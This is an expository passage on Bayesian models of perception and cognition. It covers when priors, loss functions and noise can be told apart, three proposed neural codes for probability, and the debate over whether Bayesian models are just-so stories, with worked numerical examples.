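Acerbi, Ma and Vijayakumar (2014) state the general problem in *A Framework for Testing Identifiability of Bayesian Models of Perception*. A Bayesian observer's best estimate depends only on the product of likelihood, prior and loss at each possible true value, so multiplying the prior by a positive function of the true value and dividing the loss by the same function leaves every estimate unchanged. The two pedestrians in the mist are an example.

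That manoeuvre requires a loss that depends on the true speed itself, but prior and loss can also be confounded when the loss depends only on the error. Suppose an observer estimates a car's speed with a Gaussian prior of mean m and variance 1, from a measurement x with Gaussian noise of variance a. A squared-error observer reports the posterior mean, μ = (am + x) / (1 + a), as in the rule of thumb for fog. The posterior variance is v = a / (1 + a).

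Replace the squared error with the asymmetric loss

exp(k·e) − k·e − 1

where e is the estimate minus the truth. If k is −2, underestimating a speed by 1 costs about 4.4 and overestimating it by 1 costs about 1.1, which might suit a cautious pedestrian. For an estimate t, the expected loss under the posterior is

exp(k(t − μ) + k²v/2) − k(t − μ) − 1

Its slope is zero where the exponent is zero, at t = μ − kv/2. Putting in the values of μ and v gives

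t = (a(m − k/2) + x) / (1 + a)

This equals the estimate of a squared-error observer whose prior has mean m − k/2. Since that mean does not depend on a, the match holds at every noise level. For example, a cautious pedestrian who knows that cars here usually go at 30 will give the same estimates as an even-handed pedestrian who thinks they usually go at 31, for every measurement and in any weather.

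A different asymmetric loss behaves differently. Suppose the loss grows in proportion to the size of the error, but more steeply for underestimates. The best estimate is then a fixed quantile of the posterior, which lies a fixed number z of posterior standard deviations above the mean. A squared-error observer would need a prior mean of

m + z√((1 + a) / a)

to give the same answer, and this does depend on a. For z = 0.894, roughly the 81st percentile, the required shift is 1 when a = 4 and 2 when a = 0.25. With a measurement of 32, the estimates are as follows.

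| Observer | Thick fog (a = 4) | Thin fog (a = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error, prior mean 30 | 30.4 | 31.6 |
| Squared error, prior mean 31 | 31.2 | 31.8 |
| Exponential loss with k = −2, prior mean 30 | 31.2 | 31.8 |
| 81st percentile, prior mean 30 | 31.2 | 32.0 |

In thick fog, the last three observers agree, and they would agree for any other measurement too. Adding a second noise level exposes the observer who reports a percentile, but the other two remain tied. (An experimenter cannot see the measurement inside someone's head, but can average the estimates over many trials at the same true speed, which has the same effect because the noise averages out.)

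### What simulated observers reveal

How much this matters in practice depends on the experiment, and Acerbi and colleagues devised a way to find out before running it. They built a large family of model observers with adjustable sensory noise, priors, loss functions and motor noise (imprecision in the response itself). They chose a plausible reference observer and calculated how strongly its data would, on average, support each of the others. This support depends on the number of trials and on how much the two observers' response distributions differ. Sampling observers in proportion to their support shows which priors and loss functions an experimenter might mistake for the true ones.

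In their first case, people see a time interval and reproduce it. The simulated observer did 500 trials with intervals of 494 to 847 milliseconds and 500 with intervals of 847 to 1,200 milliseconds, and its prior for each set was a smoothed version of that range. The method recovered the mean of the prior fairly well but tended to make the prior much too narrow, because sensory noise and motor noise are hard to separate in this task. Both make responses more variable and have nearly the same form, but only sensory noise should make the observer rely more on the prior. An investigator who misestimates the sensory noise will therefore misestimate the prior too.

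Acerbi and colleagues compared several remedies. Spending all 1,000 trials on one range of intervals helped only slightly. Encouraging the observer to adopt a narrower loss function, closer to the one that makes the MAP estimate optimal, made the problem much worse, because the data barely constrained the function's width. Measuring motor noise in a separate experiment removed most of the problem. Of the four designs compared, this one had a 79% chance of recovering the prior most accurately.

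The second case, the prior for slow speeds, was more encouraging. In simulations with moving stimuli at high and low contrast, the method recovered the prior and most features of the sensory noise well, even when the simulated observer could be wrong about how noisy its own senses were. When the simulated observer had no preference for slow speeds, the method correctly found none. So if people are Bayesian observers of this kind, the prior that researchers infer is probably not an artefact of the fitting, which supports the slow-speed explanation of motion illusions in that respect.

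### What several noise levels add

The speed task had two levels of sensory noise and the timing task only one. Hahn, Wang and Wei (2026) prove in *Identifiability of Bayesian models of perception* that this difference is often crucial. They consider an observer who estimates a single quantity, such as the orientation of a bar. An encoding function turns the quantity into an internal signal, Gaussian noise corrupts the signal, and the observer combines the noisy signal with a prior and chooses the estimate that minimizes a loss. The encoding may be finer for some values than for others. For instance, most people discriminate orientations better near vertical and horizontal than near the diagonals. *Fisher information*, written J, measures this fineness, and people can detect smaller differences where it is higher.

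Hahn and colleagues assume that the loss is some power p of the absolute error. This "Lp" family includes the absolute error (p = 1) and the squared error (p = 2), and the MAP estimate is a limiting case. Their analysis applies when sensory noise is small. The encoding is then the easiest part to recover, since the responses to two neighbouring orientations overlap less where the encoding is finer. If the loss is known, the prior follows from the average error, or bias. For squared error,

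bias = (slope of the log prior) / J + slope of (1/J)

The first term shifts estimates towards more probable values, and shifts them further where the encoding is coarse. The second shifts them towards values that are encoded more coarsely. Once the experimenter has measured J and the bias, the only unknown is the slope of the log prior.

If the loss is unknown and there is only one level of small noise, this no longer works. An observer with exponent p₁ is indistinguishable from one with exponent p₂ whose prior is the first observer's multiplied by

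J^((p₂ − p₁)/4)

and rescaled to add up to 1. (For the MAP estimate, the exponent to put into this formula is −1.) Suppose J is four times as high at vertical and horizontal as at the diagonals. A squared-error observer with a flat prior then behaves like an observer with p = 8 whose prior is eight times as dense at vertical and horizontal as at the diagonals. It also behaves like a MAP observer whose prior is only about a third as dense there. Depending on the assumed loss, the same data therefore indicate that people expect upright bars, slanted bars or neither. In a simulation with 10,000 trials, the quality of the fit did not single out the true exponent.

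With two levels of small noise, the encoding, prior and loss exponent can all be identified for almost every model in the class. The experimenter needs to know only that the two levels differ, not how large they are. The proof requires the encoding function to have the same shape at both levels, although simulations suggest that some departures from this are harmless. To a first approximation, the bias grows in proportion to the noise variance under every Lp loss, so only smaller corrections to this can distinguish the models, which may be why having different noise levels matters so much. In the simulations, 40,000 trials at one level were not always enough to identify the loss, and going from one level to four could help more than doubling the number of trials.

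"Almost every model" here means that a smooth prior and a smooth encoding, drawn at random and independently, have zero probability of forming an unidentifiable combination. But a brain's prior and encoding are not independent. According to the widely held *efficient coding* hypothesis, the encoding is finest for the values that occur most often, which ties it to the prior. The theorem's guarantee about random pairs doesn't cover such matched pairs, though they may still be identifiable. At least one unidentifiable combination is common in research on judgements of duration or size. It pairs Weber's law, according to which the smallest detectable difference grows in proportion to the magnitude, with a prior that is Gaussian on a logarithmic scale. Hahn and colleagues show that the loss and prior then cannot be determined separately, however many noise levels there are. They propose separating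 the two by exposing people to a different distribution of stimuli, which changes the prior. This worked in a simulation.

The cautious pedestrian example shows how much depends on the choice of loss functions. It satisfies the assumption of Gaussian noise, but its exponential loss is asymmetric and therefore lies outside the Lp family. The same confound arises with other smooth priors, not just Gaussian ones. When noise is small, multiplying any smooth prior by exp(−ks/2), where s is the true value, shifts a squared-error observer's estimates by about as much as switching to the exponential loss would. Hahn and colleagues leave asymmetric losses to future work, but such losses are common outside the laboratory, where underestimating the speed of a car is usually worse than overestimating it. The conventional assumptions may not hold even in the laboratory. In *People's cost functions in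 sensorimotor decision-making reveal complex effort costs*, Niehues, Straub and Rothkopf (2026) note that models of perception and action very often assume quadratic costs and Gaussian priors, although several studies suggest other kinds of cost.

Hahn and colleagues also tested their predictions on published data. In one experiment, people reproduced the orientation of striped patches shown for between 20 and 1,000 milliseconds. The inferred encoding was similar at all five durations and agreed with separate measurements of how well people discriminate orientations. With 2,000 trials from a single duration, the model fit almost equally well with all the exponents. When the 2,000 trials came from two very different durations, the differences in fit could be more than four times as large. Together, the nearly 10,000 trials favoured a large exponent, such as 8, and a nearly flat prior that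 matched the distribution of stimuli in the experiment. By the formula above, someone who had used a single duration and assumed squared error would have inferred a prior that gave more weight to diagonal orientations.

As the theory predicts, the loss could not be identified from data on time intervals, which followed Weber's law. *Inverse decision-making using neural amortized Bayesian actors* (2024) had already examined a model of this exceptional kind, using a neural network in place of the observer's calculations to make fitting fast. According to Hahn and colleagues, it found that a second noise level eased some of the problems, but it considered only squared error with an added penalty for acting, not the whole Lp family.

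The theorem also tolerates motor noise, provided that the noise is symmetric and equally large for all stimuli. In the timing task, motor noise grew with the interval, much as sensory noise did, so the simulations of that task don't contradict the theorem. Separate measurements are still useful in such cases. *Distilling noise characteristics and prior expectations in multisensory causal inference*, a study of how people combine sight and sound, takes a similar precaution by including tasks that use each sense alone to narrow down the priors and the noise.

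These results all assume that the data come from a Bayesian observer. Hahn and colleagues acknowledge that some data may not, and recommend checking whether the fitted model reproduces people's actual biases and variability. Sohn and Jazayeri (2021), in *Validating model-based Bayesian integration using prior–cost metamers*, used the confound as a test by switching people between pairs of priors and costs that call for the same responses. Someone who has only learned which response to give can keep responding the same way, but someone who relies on separate models of the prior and the cost has to revise both, and may make errors for a while. Their results supported the Bayesian account in an interval-timing task but not in a task where people adjusted their movements to rotated visual feedback. So two tasks that researchers had explained in the same Bayesian terms may depend on different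 kinds of learning.

### Three proposed neural codes

An investigator could try to avoid these problems by looking for the posterior itself in brain recordings, but this requires a code, a rule that links patterns of activity to probability distributions. Haefner and colleagues describe the three main proposals for such a code.

In a *probabilistic population code*, neural activity is linearly related to the logarithm of the posterior. Each neuron contributes a fixed curve over the possible speeds, scaled by its firing rate, and these curves add up to the log posterior, up to a constant. Evidence is easy to combine because adding activity multiplies probabilities. For a Gaussian posterior, the activity encodes the precision (one divided by the variance) and the mean times the precision. If sight suggests a speed of 31 with a precision of 4, and sound independently suggests 36 with a precision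 of 1, the precisions add up to 5 and the means times their precisions add up to 160, so the combined estimate is 32 with a precision of 5. Stronger activity generally means a narrower posterior. Marginalization is harder because it requires nonlinear operations, such as dividing each neuron's activity by that of its neighbours.

In a *neural sampling code*, the activity at each moment is a sample from the posterior. A neuron that stands for "the car is fast" would be active about 14% of the time after the pedestrian glimpses a slow-looking car in fog. Activity that fluctuates more reflects greater uncertainty about the variable the neurons represent. Later stages can estimate an expected loss by averaging the loss over the samples, and they can marginalize by ignoring the neurons for the other variables. The drawback is that accurate estimates take time, because a few samples give only a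 rough idea of the distribution.

In a *distributed distributional code*, a neuron's firing rate is the average of its tuning curve, weighted by the posterior. The tuning curve describes how strongly the neuron responds to each value of a variable. For example, if a neuron fires at 10 spikes per second for a slow car and 50 for a fast one, it fires at about 16 when the probability that the car is fast is 14%. Later stages can compute many other averages as weighted sums of such rates, without reconstructing the distribution. Marginalization is easy in this code, but combining evidence takes more work. When the variable has many possible values, several distributions may produce the same rates, so reading out a full posterior requires a further assumption, such as choosing the least committal distribution that fits.

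Population codes, distributed distributional codes and sampling codes are more closely related than they appear. For a broad class of distributions, including the Gaussian, the parameters carried by a population code determine those carried by a distributed distributional code, and vice versa, although converting one set into the other may take a great deal of computation. Averaging suitable functions of a sampling code's samples also gives a distributed distributional code.

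### One pattern of activity, two readings

*A probabilistic population code based on neural samples* (Shivkumar, Lange and colleagues, 2018) proves that the same neural activity can be both a sampling code and a population code. It starts from a standard model of the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to process visual input. In this model, an image is a sum of small features, such as short edges, plus Gaussian noise. Each neuron stands for one feature, and its activity is a sample from the posterior over how strongly that feature is present. The brain's model does not include orientation.

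An experimenter then shows the brain images that differ only in orientation, s. Averaging each neuron's samples and adding up the features in those proportions gives a reconstructed image. Given many samples, the log probability of an orientation depends on the squared distance between this reconstruction and the image the experimenter would show at that orientation. Expanding the square produces three terms. One depends on s but not on the activity, another depends on the activity but not on s, and the third is linear in the average activity. The result is

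p(s | activity) ∝ g(s) × exp(h(s) · r)

where r is the list of average firing rates, g(s) does not depend on the activity, and h(s) gives each neuron's weight for each orientation. This is a linear population code.

Suppose one neuron represents a vertical stroke and another a horizontal stroke, and over many samples the first is active 80% of the time and the second 30%. If their activity is read as samples, these figures are the probabilities that each stroke is present. They add up to more than 1 because both strokes could be present. But the experimenter knows that each image contains exactly one of the two, equally often and at unit strength. If the strokes do not overlap and the noise has variance 0.5, the log odds in favour of vertical are (0.8 − 0.3) / 0.5 = 1, so the probability of vertical is 73%. The same firing rates are therefore proportional to the probability of each feature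 and linearly related to the log probability of each orientation.

These two readings are compatible because they concern different variables. A claim that the cortex samples *orientations* would conflict with a claim that it holds a population code for orientation. If the variable isn't specified, evidence can look decisive when it isn't. Haefner and colleagues point out that if neurons in the primary visual cortex sampled orientations, higher contrast should reduce uncertainty about orientation and so narrow the neurons' tuning curves. The curves instead get taller but keep roughly the same shape. This counts against sampling orientations, but it is approximately what the theory predicts if the neurons sample image features. Shivkumar and colleagues show that in their model, uncertainty about orientation depends on the average of the samples, not on how much they vary. Adding noise to the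 image can therefore make orientation less certain without making the neurons' responses more variable.

The two readings differ, though, because the features belong to the generative model that the simulated brain uses, while the posterior over orientation depends on the experimenter's knowledge of the images. In the example, if the noise variance were 1 rather than 0.5, the same firing rates would imply a probability of 62%. The weights h(s) also change with the set of images, so a later brain area would have to learn new ones for each task. An investigator could read infinitely many posteriors from the same activity by choosing other variables, and Shivkumar and colleagues ask whether describing the code with such variables is parsimonious. If a representation must play a role in later computation, the population code for orientation counts as one only when a later stage reads the activity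 that way.

Neural data thus bring back the trade-off between components, with the code as an extra one, because when a coding scheme makes a wrong prediction, its defenders can blame the generative model instead, as Haefner and colleagues point out. *A General Method for Testing Bayesian Models using Neural Data* (Lengyel, Shivkumar and Haefner, 2023) proposes a way to test the generative model without fixing every detail of the code. Suppose the model predicts that the posterior for a new image is an equal mixture of the posteriors for two images already shown. In both sampling codes and distributed distributional codes, a mixture of distributions corresponds to the same mixture of responses. If a neuron's average rates for the two old images were 10 and 30, its average rate for the new one should be 20 under either code. In simulated recordings, this method separated two models of the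 visual cortex that behaviour alone could hardly distinguish, one based on the orientation of a single grating and the other on which gratings were present. The method does not work for population codes, because averaging two distributions is not the same as averaging their logarithms. If a real neuron fired at 26 instead of 20, the generative model might be wrong, or the brain might be using a population code.

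## The charge that Bayesian models of the mind are just-so stories

When a Bayesian model makes a wrong prediction, researchers can revise the prior, the likelihood, the loss function or the neural code and still call the system Bayesian. Between 2011 and 2013, three pairs of critics argued that cognitive scientists relied far too heavily on this freedom. In *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience* (2012), Bowers and Davis compared the resulting explanations to Rudyard Kipling's tales, such as the one about how the leopard got its spots, which fit the facts because Kipling made them up to fit.

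Many of the criticized researchers replied that they had never held the views attributed to them. They could say this because "the mind is Bayesian" can be a claim about what people do, how they do it, or what their neurons do. An argument against one of these claims may not affect the others.

### Marr's three levels

The neuroscientist David Marr held that a full explanation of a cognitive system has to cover three levels. The *computational level* concerns what the system does and why that suits its task. The *algorithmic level* concerns the steps it follows, and the *implementational level* concerns the physical parts that carry them out.

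In *Bayesian reverse-engineering considered as a research strategy for cognitive science*, Zednik and Jäkel describe a simple experiment that helps to distinguish the levels. People see white bars of different lengths and sort them into two equally common categories, A and B. The lengths in each category follow a Gaussian distribution with a standard deviation of 1 cm, and the mean is 10 cm for A-bars and 12 cm for B-bars. By Bayes' rule, the log odds that a bar of length x cm is a B-bar are 2(x − 11), so a 12 cm bar has an 88% probability of being one. To make as few mistakes as possible, a person should answer "A" below 11 cm and "B" above it. A model that follows this rule is the *ideal observer* for the task, meaning that it performs as well as possible given the task's true statistics.

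The ideal observer is a computational-level model, and people could match its answers using different algorithms. One person might calculate both likelihoods, multiply each by its prior and compare the results. Another might remember a length of 11 cm and compare each bar with it. Both would give the same answer for every bar, and which neurons did the comparing would be a separate question.

### Jones and Love: explanation without mechanism

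Matt Jones and Bradley Love, in *Bayesian Fundamentalism or Enlightenment?* (2011), objected that much Bayesian research tries to explain behaviour from rational principles alone, without considering the psychological or neural processes behind it. They saw a resemblance to behaviourism, which had also set mechanisms aside, and to evolutionary psychology. Hahn (2014), in *The Bayesian boom*, a defence of Bayesian modelling, lists their other complaints. They thought that Bayesian models made too little use of measurements of the environment, and that many of them merely restated existing theories about mechanisms. They also considered Bayes' rule itself trivial, a kind of vote counting. (On a logarithmic scale, the prior and each independent piece of evidence contribute a number, and the rule adds them up.)

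One of the models Hahn discusses illustrates how much a rational analysis can leave open. The psychologist John Anderson proposed that people sort unlabelled objects into categories in order to predict features they haven't yet seen. His model needs a prior for whether the next object belongs to an existing category or a new one. If people have already sorted n objects, the prior probability of a category with k members is

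ck / (1 − c + cn)

and the prior probability of a new category is (1 − c) / (1 − c + cn). The number c, called the coupling parameter, lies between 0 and 1. Suppose that there are ten objects so far, six in one category and four in another. If c is 0.3, the next object has a 49% prior probability of joining the larger category, 32% of joining the smaller one and 19% of starting a new one. If c is 0.9, the figures are 59%, 40% and 1%. The goal of predicting features does not determine c, yet the model's behaviour depends heavily on it.

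The model's predictions also depend on which algorithm it uses to approximate the optimal answer. It has to approximate because there are 115,975 ways to divide just ten objects into categories. Anyone who tests the model therefore tests an algorithm along with the rational analysis, which supports Jones and Love's view that the two belong together.

Hahn instead concludes that a model can be flexible without being vague. Once a researcher has chosen c and an approximation, the model makes specific predictions that can be compared with those of other models. When researchers made these comparisons, some rival models performed better. Nobody concluded that people categorize irrationally, because categories may serve purposes other than predicting features.

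Chater, Goodman and colleagues (2011) replied in *The imaginary fundamentalists* that no one held the position Jones and Love criticized. They said that Bayesian researchers care a great deal about algorithms, representations and neural circuits, and compare models rigorously. But the position was not entirely imaginary. Bowers and Davis, in *Is That What Bayesians Believe?*, quote Anderson's statement that a rational theory "focuses us on what is outside the head rather than what is inside". In their response to commentators, *Pinning down the theoretical commitments of Bayesian cognitive models*, Jones and Love (2011) asked researchers to distinguish advances in the mathematics of inference from contributions to psychological theory, and recommended a "Bayesian Enlightenment" that combines rational analysis with the study of mechanisms. Both sides wanted much the same kind of research and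 disagreed mainly about how much of it was already being done.

This is a good objection to a computational-level model offered as a complete explanation, but it gives no reason to think that the algorithm the model leaves out is non-Bayesian.

### Bowers and Davis: adjustable priors, likelihoods and utilities

Bowers and Davis distinguished two groups of researchers. *Methodological* Bayesians use optimal models as a benchmark for behaviour and make no claim about how the mind works. *Theoretical* Bayesians hold that the mind carries out Bayesian computations, or approximates them. For Bowers and Davis, a Bayesian algorithm must store priors as probability distributions, estimate likelihoods from incoming data, and multiply the two for at least some of the alternative hypotheses. Their complaint about adjustable assumptions applies to both groups, because fitting a benchmark to the data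 weakens it as a benchmark.

One of their main examples is the prior for slow speeds, which explains why things appear to move more slowly at low contrast. Weiss, Simoncelli and Adelson, who proposed this model of motion perception in 2002, acknowledged that they had no direct evidence for the prior. If a measurement x has Gaussian noise with variance σ², the MAP estimate z satisfies

z = x + σ² × (slope of the log prior at z)

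A prior that favours slow speeds has a negative slope. If the slope is −0.5 and the noise variance is 1 at high contrast and 4 at low contrast, the estimate is 0.5 too low at high contrast and 2 too low at low contrast.

In 2006, researchers reported that fast-moving stimuli often look *faster* at low contrast. Stocker and Simoncelli responded that their Bayesian model could fit such data with a prior that rises again at high speeds. Where the prior rises, the same formula pushes speed estimates up instead of down. Bowers and Davis objected that the only motivation for the new prior was the data it had to fit. They also pointed out that Weiss and colleagues had changed the likelihood by adding a function relating actual to perceived contrast, simply because it improved the fit.

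With these adjustments, the direction of the illusion no longer counts as evidence for the model, but the model is still falsifiable. Suppose that contrast affects the noise in the same way at every speed, and that the slope of the log prior changes little over the range of a single estimate. Under the formula, the shifts at two contrasts must then have the same ratio at every speed, whatever the prior. In the example, the ratio is 4 to 1, so fast stimuli could look 2 units too fast at low contrast and 0.5 too fast at high contrast, but not 2 and 1.5.

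Bowers and Davis wanted a reason other than the illusions themselves, such as measurements of how fast things actually move, to expect this speed prior. The simulations in which Acerbi and colleagues recovered speed priors do not provide one.

Their example of an adjusted likelihood was the Bayesian Reader, Dennis Norris's model of how people recognize words. People recognize TABLE more quickly after a brief flash of "talbe", but the original model could not account for this because of how it encoded letters. A later version borrowed a different encoding from another model, which changed how similar "talbe" was to TABLE and therefore how strongly it counted as evidence for that word. Norris had written in 2006 that data had played no part in shaping the model. The prior was flexible too. Norris originally based it on how common each word is, but allowed that it could also reflect other influences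 on recognition, such as the age at which people learn a word.

Bowers and Davis take their example of an adjusted utility function from football. Goalkeepers save the most penalties when they wait to see where the ball is going, but they nearly always dive early. Bar-Eli, Azar and Lurie (2009) argued that diving early is optimal if goalkeepers also care about looking as though they tried. Suppose that waiting saves 30% of penalties, diving early saves 15%, and each goal conceded has a loss of 1. The expected losses are 0.70 for waiting and 0.85 for diving, so the goalkeeper should wait. But if conceding a goal without having dived adds 0.3 to the loss, the expected loss of waiting rises to 0.91, so diving is better. Bowers and Davis thought this explanation plausible, but were troubled that if goalkeepers had waited, researchers could have called that optimal too, using the ordinary loss.

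Their most revealing case is Wason's selection task, in which people see four cards showing A, K, 2 and 7 and choose which to turn over to test the rule "if there is an A on one side, there is a 2 on the other". Only the A and the 7 can reveal a violation, but people tend to choose the A and the 2. Oaksford and Chater (1994) proposed that people are trying to find out whether As and 2s go together at all, and choose the cards from which they can expect to learn the most about this. Their model predicts the usual choices if As and 2s are rare.

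A simplified version of the model shows why rarity matters. Suppose it is equally probable that every A has a 2 on the other side (the rule) and that the letters and numbers are unrelated. Suppose also that 10% of all cards have an A and 20% have a 2. A 2 then has an A on the other side 50% of the time if the rule holds and 10% of the time if it doesn't, so turning it over is informative. Turning over the 7 is less informative, because it never has an A on the other side if the rule holds and has one only 10% of the time if it doesn't. The table gives the expected information from each card, in bits, for this case and for one in which both symbols are common.

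| Card | 10% of cards have an A, 20% a 2 | 50% of cards have an A, 60% a 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.61 | 0.24 |
| K | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| 7 | 0.05 | 0.31 |

When the symbols are rare, the A and the 2 are the best cards. When they are common, the 7 is best and the 2 is worst.

Bowers and Davis noted that As and 2s are not rare among the four cards on the table. A meta-analysis of 65 experiments on closely related reasoning problems also found that the model fitted only if the corresponding probabilities were fairly high. Oaksford and Chater answered that people take "if A then 2" as a conjecture in the selection task and as an assertion in the other problems. That may be true, but they proposed it in response to the data. They also had to appeal to the practical context to explain why people don't turn over all four cards, since every card provides some information. But the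 rarity assumption predicts, independently of this explanation, that people who learn that both symbols are common should choose the 7 more often.

Hahn replies to Bowers and Davis that the Bayesian formalism does not require this much freedom. In many experiments from the 1960s, people drew coloured poker chips from bags whose composition they knew. If one bag is 70% red, the other is 30% red, and each is equally likely to be in use, then after two red chips (each put back before the next draw) the probability that they came from the mostly red bag is 84%. The researcher has no parameter to adjust. Hahn's own study with Harris also had no free parameters. It asked people where the police should expect to find a body, given the testimony of unreliable witnesses. An investigator could still suppose that people distrusted the instructions, as Shmaya and Yariv's result allows. Hahn also credits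 Oaksford and Chater with bringing detailed numerical predictions to a field that had previously dealt with qualitative effects. These examples show that Bayesian models are not always too flexible, but the particular models that Bowers and Davis criticized may still be.

### A framework, and an answer to the question why

In 2012, Griffiths, Chater and colleagues replied to Bowers and Davis in *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)*. They distinguished a *model*, which makes specific assumptions about a particular phenomenon, from a *framework*, which is a set of tools for building models. Data can refute a Bayesian model, but no single result refutes the Bayesian framework, just as none refutes the theory of evolution by natural selection. A framework survives if it keeps leading to correct new predictions and fails if its models constantly need patching.

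One of their examples of a new prediction is that information passed from person to person should gradually change to match people's priors if everyone in the chain learns and remembers by Bayesian inference. Researchers can test this with any kind of material and have also used it to measure priors.

They added that other frameworks are just as flexible, but that their flexibility is less explicit. In some neural network models of reading, for example, each word's starting activity is proportional to the logarithm of its frequency only because this fits the data. Bowers and Davis replied that they had never said Bayesian models had more free parameters than others, and that they had stressed flexibility because Bayesian researchers often claimed their models had fewer.

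Griffiths and colleagues also said that Bayesian modelling aims to explain why people behave as they do, and rarely to show that they are optimal. If people's behaviour matches the best solution to a problem, that may be the reason for the behaviour. They compared this with Marr's example of bird flight. Aerodynamics explains why a wing has its shape without describing bones and muscles, and an anatomist's account of those is not a competing theory. They doubted that anyone was a theoretical Bayesian in Bowers and Davis's sense, and saw no need for the algorithms that approximate Bayesian inference to be "intrinsically" Bayesian.

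In their rejoinder, Bowers and Davis cited article titles and passages that seemed to contradict this. Weiss and colleagues had called their paper "Motion illusions as optimal percepts", and a 2011 review by Tenenbaum, Griffiths and others described work on "pushing Bayesian models down through the algorithmic and implementation levels". Bowers and Davis also questioned the value of a purely methodological approach. They argued that sensible non-Bayesian solutions usually resemble the optimal one because they also use past experience. A detailed account of the optimum would therefore be valuable mainly when it led to a surprising prediction that other models had missed, which they thought was rare.

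Their strongest point is that a model's success may not support the explanation it offers, because another set of priors and likelihoods might fit equally well. For instance, the cautious pedestrian and the even-handed one give identical estimates of speed, but the first fears underestimating it and the second expects faster cars. Giving up claims about the algorithm therefore does not solve the problem of adjustable assumptions. If anything, it makes independent evidence for the prior more important, because the assumptions are then the theory's whole content. Griffiths and colleagues accept that a model's content consists of claims about the problem people are solving.

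A similar disagreement arose over neurons. Griffiths and colleagues said that the central question for a neural theory is whether neurons encode only single values or also how certain those values are. They considered the evidence encouraging, citing for instance that neurons take account of each signal's reliability when they combine signals from different senses. Bowers and Davis replied that the theory had become so broad that a graded pattern of activity influencing later processing would be enough to confirm it, and that nearly every theory in psychology assumes such patterns. Sensitivity to reliability is a more demanding test, but a heuristic signal of uncertainty could also pass it.

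### The neglected rivals

Bowers and Davis's other main complaint was that Bayesian researchers seldom test their models against good non-Bayesian ones. Their leading example is a 2006 study in which Griffiths and Tenenbaum asked students to make everyday predictions, such as how long a man who is now 39 will live. The Bayesian model used real statistics as its prior and gave the median of the posterior as its prediction. The students' answers often matched it, which Griffiths and Tenenbaum took as evidence against heuristics that ignore priors.

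Mozer, Pashler and Homaei (2008) then matched the same data with a model in which each student relied on just two remembered cases. Bowers and Davis suggested an even simpler explanation for the life span answers, that students might know people live to about 75 and add a few years for anyone already older. In later experiments, the Bayesian model did better than the two-memory model. Griffiths and colleagues also listed several papers that compare Bayesian models with alternatives, including one on visual search that tested seven of them. Bowers and Davis replied that they had written that such comparisons were made "rarely", not "never", and that the alternatives were often straw men.

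A model based on memories, however, may not be a rival to a Bayesian one. Griffiths and colleagues describe algorithms in which stored examples act as samples from the prior, and their similarity to the current input acts as the likelihood. Suppose our pedestrian remembers ten cars, eight slow and two fast. When a car looks slow in fog, each memory of a slow car becomes active with strength 0.6 and each memory of a fast car with strength 0.4. The memories of fast cars then contribute 0.8 of the total activity of 5.6, or 14%, which is the correct posterior probability that the car is fast. The pedestrian stores no number for the prior and never works through Bayes' rule, consciously or unconsciously.

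Two memories are still a sample from the prior, though a very small one. Mozer and colleagues' result is therefore compatible with the claim that the students were sensitive to real-world frequencies, but it undermines the stronger conclusion that they had detailed and accurate priors. The Bayesian model's good fit also cannot show that the students' algorithm was Bayesian in Bowers and Davis's sense.

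### Marcus and Davis: choosing the task and the model

In *How robust are probabilistic models of higher-level cognition?*, Marcus and Davis (2013) argued that the evidence looked better than it was because researchers selectively reported the tasks and models that worked. In one study, people judged whether towers of blocks on a screen would fall. Their answers closely matched those of a model that combined correct Newtonian physics with Gaussian noise in the blocks' perceived positions. The researchers concluded that people generally use Newtonian principles and probabilistic representations to reason about physical objects.

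Marcus and Davis applied the same model to balance beams, which obey the same physics, adding noise to the perceived weights as well as to the positions. The model predicted that people would always be right for a wide range of arrangements. But children and many untrained adults make systematic mistakes, for example by counting the weights and ignoring their distance from the pivot. If one side has three equal weights at a distance of 2 and the other has two at a distance of 4, someone who only counts will choose the wrong side, because 3 × 2 is less than 2 × 4. They can see the distances clearly, so perceptual noise does not explain the error.

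This is evidence against the claim that people generally use the correct physics. They might still reason probabilistically, because someone could believe that only the number of weights matters and make Bayesian inferences from that belief.

Marcus and Davis also criticise the choice of model for the everyday predictions. One question asked how long a poem is if a friend's favourite line is line 5. The Bayesian model assumed that any line is equally likely to be a favourite. Marcus and Davis checked a collection of favourite passages and found that most came from the beginning or end of a poem, with last lines about twice as common as first lines. This changes the prediction a great deal. If every favourite were a first or last line, a poem whose favourite line is line 5 would have exactly five lines. Another question asked for the total earnings of a film that has earned $10 million so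 far. The model assumed that the question was equally likely to be asked at any stage of a film's earnings, but successful films earn most of their money early. *The Dark Knight*, which earned $533 million in total, had already made $158 million after three days. Taking this into account lowers the optimal prediction, which makes people's answers overestimates.

Griffiths and colleagues had defended the study on the ground that its priors came from real data. That is a good answer to the charge that the researchers invented the priors, but it doesn't help here, because they measured only the distribution of poem lengths and assumed the probability of hearing about line 5 of a poem of a given length.

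The decision rule can matter just as much. Frank and Goodman (2012) showed people a blue square, a blue circle and a green square, and asked them to bet on which one a speaker meant by "blue". In their model, speakers choose words in proportion to how specific they are. A speaker who means the circle says "circle" two thirds of the time and "blue" one third of the time, because "circle" fits one object and "blue" fits two. A speaker who means the blue square says "blue" half the time. If speakers are twice as likely to mention the circle as the blue square, which is about what the published bets imply, the two objects have weights of 2 × 1/3 and 1 × 1/2. The listener should then bet $57 of $100 on the circle and $43 on the blue square, which agreed very well with people's actual bets.

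Marcus and Davis calculated what happens under other rules:

| Speaker's choice of word | Listener's bet | On the blue circle | On the blue square |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to specificity | In proportion to probability | $57 | $43 |
| Always the most specific word | In proportion to probability | $0 | $100 |
| In proportion to specificity | Everything on the most probable object | $100 | $0 |

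Marcus and Davis pointed out that the version that fits is not the optimal one, because standard decision theory recommends always taking the best option. They also suspected that the instruction to divide the money encouraged people to spread their bets. These are objections to calling the behaviour optimal. The listener uses Bayes' rule in the same way in every row, so the data could just as well come from Bayesian inference followed by an imperfect choice.

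Zednik and Jäkel, who take up all three critiques, defend such adjustments as "tweaks" in a longer process. Researchers begin with an ideal observer, modify it until it fits people's behaviour, and then use it to form hypotheses about algorithms and neurons. In the task with the bars, real people's answers would change gradually from "A" to "B" instead of switching abruptly at 11 cm, and they might favour one category. If someone's switching point were 11.5 cm, a modeller could attribute it to a 73% prior for A, or to a belief that wrongly answering "B" is 2.7 times as bad as wrongly answering "A". Zednik and Jäkel concede that researchers make these changes unsystematically and may well arrive at conflicting explanations. They describe modelling fairly, but a tweak remains a guess until someone tests it on other data, as the critics were asking.

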